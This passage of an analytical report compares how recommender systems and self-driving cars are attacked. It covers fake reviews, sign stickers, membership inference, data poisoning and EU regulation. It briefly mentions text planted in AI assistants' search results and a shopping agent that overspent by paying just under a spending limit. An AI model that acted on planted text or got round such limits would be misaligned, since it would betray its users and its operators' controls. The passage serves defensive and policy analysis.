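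Attackers of a recommender usually need many fake clicks or ratings because those from genuine users dilute them. A car doesn't combine data from thousands of users to detect a stop sign, so one altered sign could be enough to fool it. But the alteration has to work on that particular car, and nearly all the stickers that Wang, Xie and colleagues tried in the car park failed. Planted text in an AI assistant's search results is more like a sticker than a fake rating, because a single text can be enough.

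### Surprising, wrong or tampered with

Somebody can check whether a car was right about a stop sign, because the sign is either there or it isn't. Some recommendations are almost as easy to check. A driver who ignores Waze can find out that a road it marked red is clear, and a biopsy may settle a diagnosis. Feeds are much harder to check, because nobody can say how many Romanians TikTok should have shown Georgescu's videos to. Investigators would have to estimate what the feed would have done without the campaign.

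The MIT team behind the 2020 white paper later interviewed people in the field about how they deal with this uncertainty. *Trusting the Needle in the Haystack*, by Shukla, Parada and Pearlson, covers 20 interviews in 15 organisations, including two retailers, two financial firms and a healthcare start-up. The interviewees were nine managers, four developers, four security experts or consultants, two academics and a regulator. The team labelled their comments and grouped similar ones into seven themes.

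One theme supports the white paper's concern that people struggle to tell a surprising but valid output from a hacked one. Engineers normally test software by giving it known data and checking for the expected result, but this works badly for a system that is meant to produce surprising results. One interviewee wondered how an operator could tell whether a system was "just acting up" or under attack.

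Tampering is harder to find in recommenders than in cars, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an attacker has tampered with 100 of a recommender's 100,000 suggestions. All 100 look odd, but so do 5 percent of the genuine ones, because the recommender sometimes finds something unusual. An investigator would have to examine 5,095 odd suggestions to find all 100, or about 51 for each tampered one. Now suppose a fleet of cars passes 100,000 stop signs and fails to stop at 110 of them. Stickers caused 100 of these failures, and ordinary faults caused the other ten. The investigator has only 110 cases to examine, and the ten faults also need repair.

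Shukla and colleagues describe a failure that anyone could recognise. Researchers at Keen Labs, a Chinese security group, put three small stickers on the road at an intersection, and a Tesla followed the false lane marking into the wrong lane. Other cases are less clear, since a passenger in a car that brakes suddenly may not know whether it avoided a real danger or reacted to a false signal. The car's recordings may later show which it was, but a record of someone's shopping can't show which kettle they should have bought.

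The team focuses on surprising outputs and leaves out ordinary-looking ones, which a skilled attacker will try to produce and which may be the harder problem. A warning system that flagged only odd results would miss both Practice Fusion's menu, which listed opioids among eight other treatments, and the bought reviews on Amazon, which raised average ratings by only a fraction of a star.

One company in the study runs inputs that imitate a real user through its system and watches the results, a check that could help with this. A shop could keep a few test accounts with constant behaviour and investigate if their recommendations suddenly change. A new fashion could also change the recommendations, but the shop would know that the cause lay outside those accounts.

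Developers also told the team that they want a person to check a system's output before the system trains on it. This seems feasible for a program that suggests a few hundred diagnoses a week, but not for LinkedIn, which retrains its ranking models every day on what its members click.

The study is too small to show how common these views are, and Shukla and colleagues don't report how many interviewees held each one. They chose organisations where AI was already important, and don't list a carmaker among them. They collected opinions but didn't test whether managers could tell genuine outputs from tampered ones. The experiments with doctors are better evidence on that point and support the same worry. One interviewee answered "I think nobody has asked me that yet" when the team asked whether their organisation measured the security of its AI.

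### Three dollars each

The interviews also suggested that managers should set priorities by how a company uses its system. The MIT team compares a hacked car, which could kill someone, with a hacked credit-scoring system, which at worst would deny someone credit. This is reasonable for a single decision, but an attack on a recommender can affect a great many decisions:

total harm = people reached × share who follow the advice × average harm to each

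In Akesson and colleagues' experiment, fake reviews cost shoppers about 12 cents of value per dollar spent. At that rate, a million people who each spent $25 would lose $3 million in total, but only $3 each. Few would complain, and most would never see the list the shop would have shown them without the fake reviews. By contrast, the authorities found out when Waymo's cars drove into closed lanes.

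A person who receives false advice usually has some time to reject it, while a passenger may have none once a car has misread a junction. Attacks on recommenders aren't always slower, though. A false jam appeared on Waze within minutes, while malicious code could sit in a car for months before an attacker used it.

### After the fakes are gone

Removing false data and retraining the model should remove its direct effect. The indirect effect may last longer, because real people have reacted to the manipulated recommendations, and their reactions are genuine data. Suppose an attack gives a kettle E extra appearances a day. After the shop deletes the fakes, genuine clicks preserve a share r of the extra exposure from each day to the next:

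extra appearances after n days = E × rⁿ

If r is 0.9, half of the advantage disappears within a week. If r is 0.99, losing half takes 69 days, and if r is 1, the advantage never fades. The real value surely varies between sites and products. On Amazon, products kept their better search positions after the company deleted the fake reviews, which would fit an r close to 1, at least for a while.

People can also retain the error. In an experiment by Vicente and co-authors, medical students kept making a faulty AI's mistake after they had stopped using it, and retraining the model would not fix their error.

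A sticker on a stop sign has no such aftermath. The sticker no longer affects the car once it has driven past, and the city can clean the sign. Malicious code lasts longer, but the company can replace it once somebody finds it.

Victims of a manipulated recommender often can't be compensated because nobody knows who they are. Practice Fusion's sales forecast, for example, doesn't identify which patients would take extended-release opioids because of the alerts. Romania could restore voters' choice only by rerunning the whole election. A car company, by contrast, usually knows which of its cars crashed and who was inside.

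### Why attackers want the recommender to keep working

A seller who buys reviews on Amazon can recover the cost through extra sales, but putting a sticker on a stop sign brings in no comparable income. Someone might attack a car for revenge, for a ransom or to lower a carmaker's share price, but these motives are rarer, and the attacker could be prosecuted for killing someone. Activists immobilised the driverless taxis in San Francisco, and researchers carried out most of the other attacks on cars described in the previous section. Ordinary businesses, by contrast, bought reviews on Amazon and planted notes in AI assistants.

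This difference in motive also affects who notices the attack. A seller who has bought a better position on Amazon needs shoppers to keep trusting Amazon and so has good reason to be discreet, whereas the activists wanted people to see the stationary cars.

### What attackers can steal

Recommenders can also reveal what people have bought or watched. In *You Might Also Like* (2011), Joseph Calandrino and four colleagues, including Arvind Narayanan, inferred individual users' hidden transactions from public recommendations. They tested their methods on Amazon, the music service Last.fm and two other sites.

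Suppose a woman has publicly reviewed five obscure novels. An attacker regularly checks the list of related purchases beside each one. One week, a guide to living with Parkinson's disease moves up on all five lists. Somebody who owns all five novels has probably just bought the guide, and the reviewer is one of the few people who do. The attack works best with unpopular items. If three buyers of a novel also own the guide, a fourth raises that count by a third. If 3,000 do, one more raises it by only 0.03 percent, which is unlikely to change the list.

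An attacker can use fake profiles for a more direct method on user-based recommenders. The attacker creates several accounts that copy what is publicly known about the woman's purchases, so that their nearest neighbours are one another and the woman herself. If the site recommends the fakes a book that none of them has bought, it probably comes from her history. Lam and Riedl's fakes also resembled real viewers, but they were meant to influence those viewers rather than spy on them.

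Membership inference tries to determine whether a model's training data included a particular person's data or a particular record. A standard attack on a classifier uses the model's confidence, which tends to be higher for examples from its training data. Recommenders usually don't display confidence scores, so *Membership Inference Attacks Against Recommender Systems* (2021) assumes that the attacker sees only the recommended items. If those items match a person's known tastes unusually well, that suggests the model was trained on her data.

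*Membership Inference Attacks on Recommender System* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is the first comprehensive survey of such attacks. It warns that someone who links a purchase record in the training data to a particular user can learn about that user's peculiarities. Just knowing that someone's data was used for training may also be revealing. If a clinic trained a recommender only on its HIV patients, a successful attack would disclose a diagnosis. But people can also use the method to check whether a company has used their data.

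An attacker who copies a recommender's model can test fake profiles on the copy before using them to poison the platform. In Xie and colleagues' experiments, fake profiles worked best when the model used to test them had the same design as the platform's, so an attacker with a good copy should need fewer fake accounts. However, the copy won't give the attacker the platform's private data, all of which Xie and colleagues let their attackers see.

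An attacker can rehearse more easily against a car than against a shop's recommender, because they can buy the car and try stickers on it in private for months. The manufacturer may never find out. The recommender runs on the shop's computers, so every trial leaves a record there. An attacker with a copy of the model has some of the same privacy as one who buys a car.

Cars and navigation apps also hold valuable data. The ghost riders on Waze could follow a driver, and a driverless taxi records the streets it passes and where its passengers go.

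### Systems that fit both columns

A shopping agent reads the same descriptions and reviews as an ordinary recommender, but it can also complete the purchase. Attackers can therefore use the cheap methods that work on recommenders, and the shopper may not see the result until the agent has paid. If the shop accepts returns, a bad purchase is still easier to reverse than a collision. It makes sense to ask separately who can influence a system's choice and who carries it out, because a shopping agent is as open to outside influence as a recommender and, like a self-driving car, can carry out some choices itself.

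Advice that people follow automatically is another difficult case. When the simulated AI gave inexperienced radiologists a wrong category, they chose the correct one only about 20 percent of the time. A machine that applied its own suggestions would have done little worse in those cases. But even people who follow every suggestion do part of the task themselves. A driver who accepts every detour from Waze still watches the road and brakes for a child, so a false traffic report can change only the route.

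Cars that learn from fleet data are vulnerable in some of the same ways as recommenders. Suppose 500 cars a day pass a stop sign altered with stickers, giving the company 5,000 pictures of it after ten days. If staff correctly label the pictures as stop signs, the attacker has helped the company train cars that resist the stickers. If software labels them with the old model's wrong readings, cars that never passed the sign could learn the same mistake. The company could also train its cars on data about where they brake. Someone who repeatedly stepped in front of them at one spot might then cause the whole fleet to slow down there, much as fake accounts can change what a feed shows other users.

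The company still has an advantage over a social network because it can usually establish the truth. It can look at the picture, visit the junction and test an update before releasing it. A social network has no similar way to find out whether a like was sincere.

### How much autonomy to allow

Security agencies have concentrated on the second question, who carries out the decision. In 2025, France's national cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, published *Building trust in AI through a cyber risk-based approach*, which agencies from 18 other countries co-signed. It recommends adjusting a system's autonomy to the risk and to how critical its actions are, with human validation where necessary. It also advises organisations to limit AI's role in automating critical actions on other computer systems, and to plan for working without AI when it fails.

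The agencies consider planted instructions especially dangerous when an AI system is connected to industrial equipment, because it acts directly on the physical world. Their advice is easy to apply there. A chemical plant could let a model propose valve settings but require an engineer to approve large changes. The owner of a shopping agent could set a spending limit, but the limit has to suit the purchase. A general limit of $50 would not have stopped the agent in the *AgentLAB* tests that overspent by paying $49.99.

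Limiting autonomy does much less for ordinary recommenders than for machines that act, because recommenders already leave the decision to a person. People decided how to vote after using TikTok's feed, and doctors decided whether to prescribe opioids when using Practice Fusion's software. The agencies recognise that badly trained staff can rely too much on automation and miss abnormal behaviour, and recommend training. But the AI-trained doctors in Pakistan still did worse when the advice was wrong. It would probably help more to limit how far any new account, seller or sponsor can change the results, as Resnick and Sami's algorithm does with new raters.

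ANSSI and its partners also write that poisoning a model's training data takes significant effort, partly because developers' practices tend to make models more resilient. That may be true when developers choose their data carefully, but it is less reassuring for a platform that must accept new data from millions of strangers every day.

### The EU's cybersecurity duty

The European Union's AI Act sets cybersecurity requirements for what it calls high-risk systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 15*, these systems must resist unauthorised third parties who try to exploit vulnerabilities to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, developers must take measures against data poisoning, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attacks on confidentiality. If a system keeps learning after release, they must also reduce the risk that biased outputs will influence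 its later inputs.

The duty does not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law, postponed it to 2 December 2027 for systems whose use is on the Act's high-risk list, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. One reason for the delay was the lack of technical standards. By October 2026 only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, was ready, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated since its publication.

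Most of the recommenders in the earlier cases would fall outside the duty even after those dates. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that the list of high-risk uses is exhaustive. The list includes software that sorts job applications or scores people's credit, but not software that recommends films or products.

| System | Does the duty apply? |
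|---|---|
| Film or shopping recommender | No |
| General social media feed | No, according to the draft guidelines |
| Recommender for targeting political advertisements | Yes |
| App that matches voters with parties | Yes |
| Diagnostic software | Yes, if it is a medical device that needs an outside assessment |
| Navigation app | Probably not, if it only offers convenience |
| Driverless car | Not directly, but EU vehicle law is due to adopt similar requirements |

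The election examples come from the European Commission's draft *Administration of justice and democratic processes*. Its test is whether the developer intends the system to influence votes. *Intentionality Unlocked* (2026), an analysis by the European Partnership for Democracy, quotes the draft's statement that general recommenders "de facto, have the potential to influence political opinions", but the draft still excludes them. TikTok's feed so falls outside this duty, although the Digital Services Act requires the company to deal with risks to elections.

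EPD wants the Commission to include recommenders that a company has specifically tuned to amplify or suppress election content. That would close one gap, but it wouldn't cover a general feed that outsiders manipulated, because the outsiders' intentions are not the developer's. The final guidelines are due by the end of 2026.

The Commission's approach also differs from ANSSI's. Under the draft guidelines, a developer can't avoid the high-risk class by having a person approve the output, because that doesn't change what the system is for. At most, human involvement can help show that a task is minor, such as preparing material for someone else's assessment. The American FDA, by contrast, exempts some clinical software partly because a doctor can review its advice. The Commission's position seems safer, given the experiments on automation bias.

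Even where the duty applies, its wording fits some attacks on recommenders poorly. Someone who clicks from an ordinary account may be an authorised user, and Practice Fusion's client had a contract. The Act's mention of data poisoning should cover many false clicks, but it would not cover alerts that followed fixed rules. The Act also deals with feedback loops separately from attacks. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) likewise discusses them under non-adversarial robustness, meaning a system's ability to cope with unintentional changes. An attacker who repeatedly reacts to a system's recommendations creates a feedback loop deliberately, so developers would need to consider the requirements on feedback loops and attacks together.

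Systems already on the market when the duty begins must comply only if their developers later change the design significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design stays the same. Retraining a recommender every day changes its parameters but arguably not its design. A company that released a job-matching system in 2027 could therefore perhaps keep training it on new data for years without having to meet the requirement to protect that data from poisoning.
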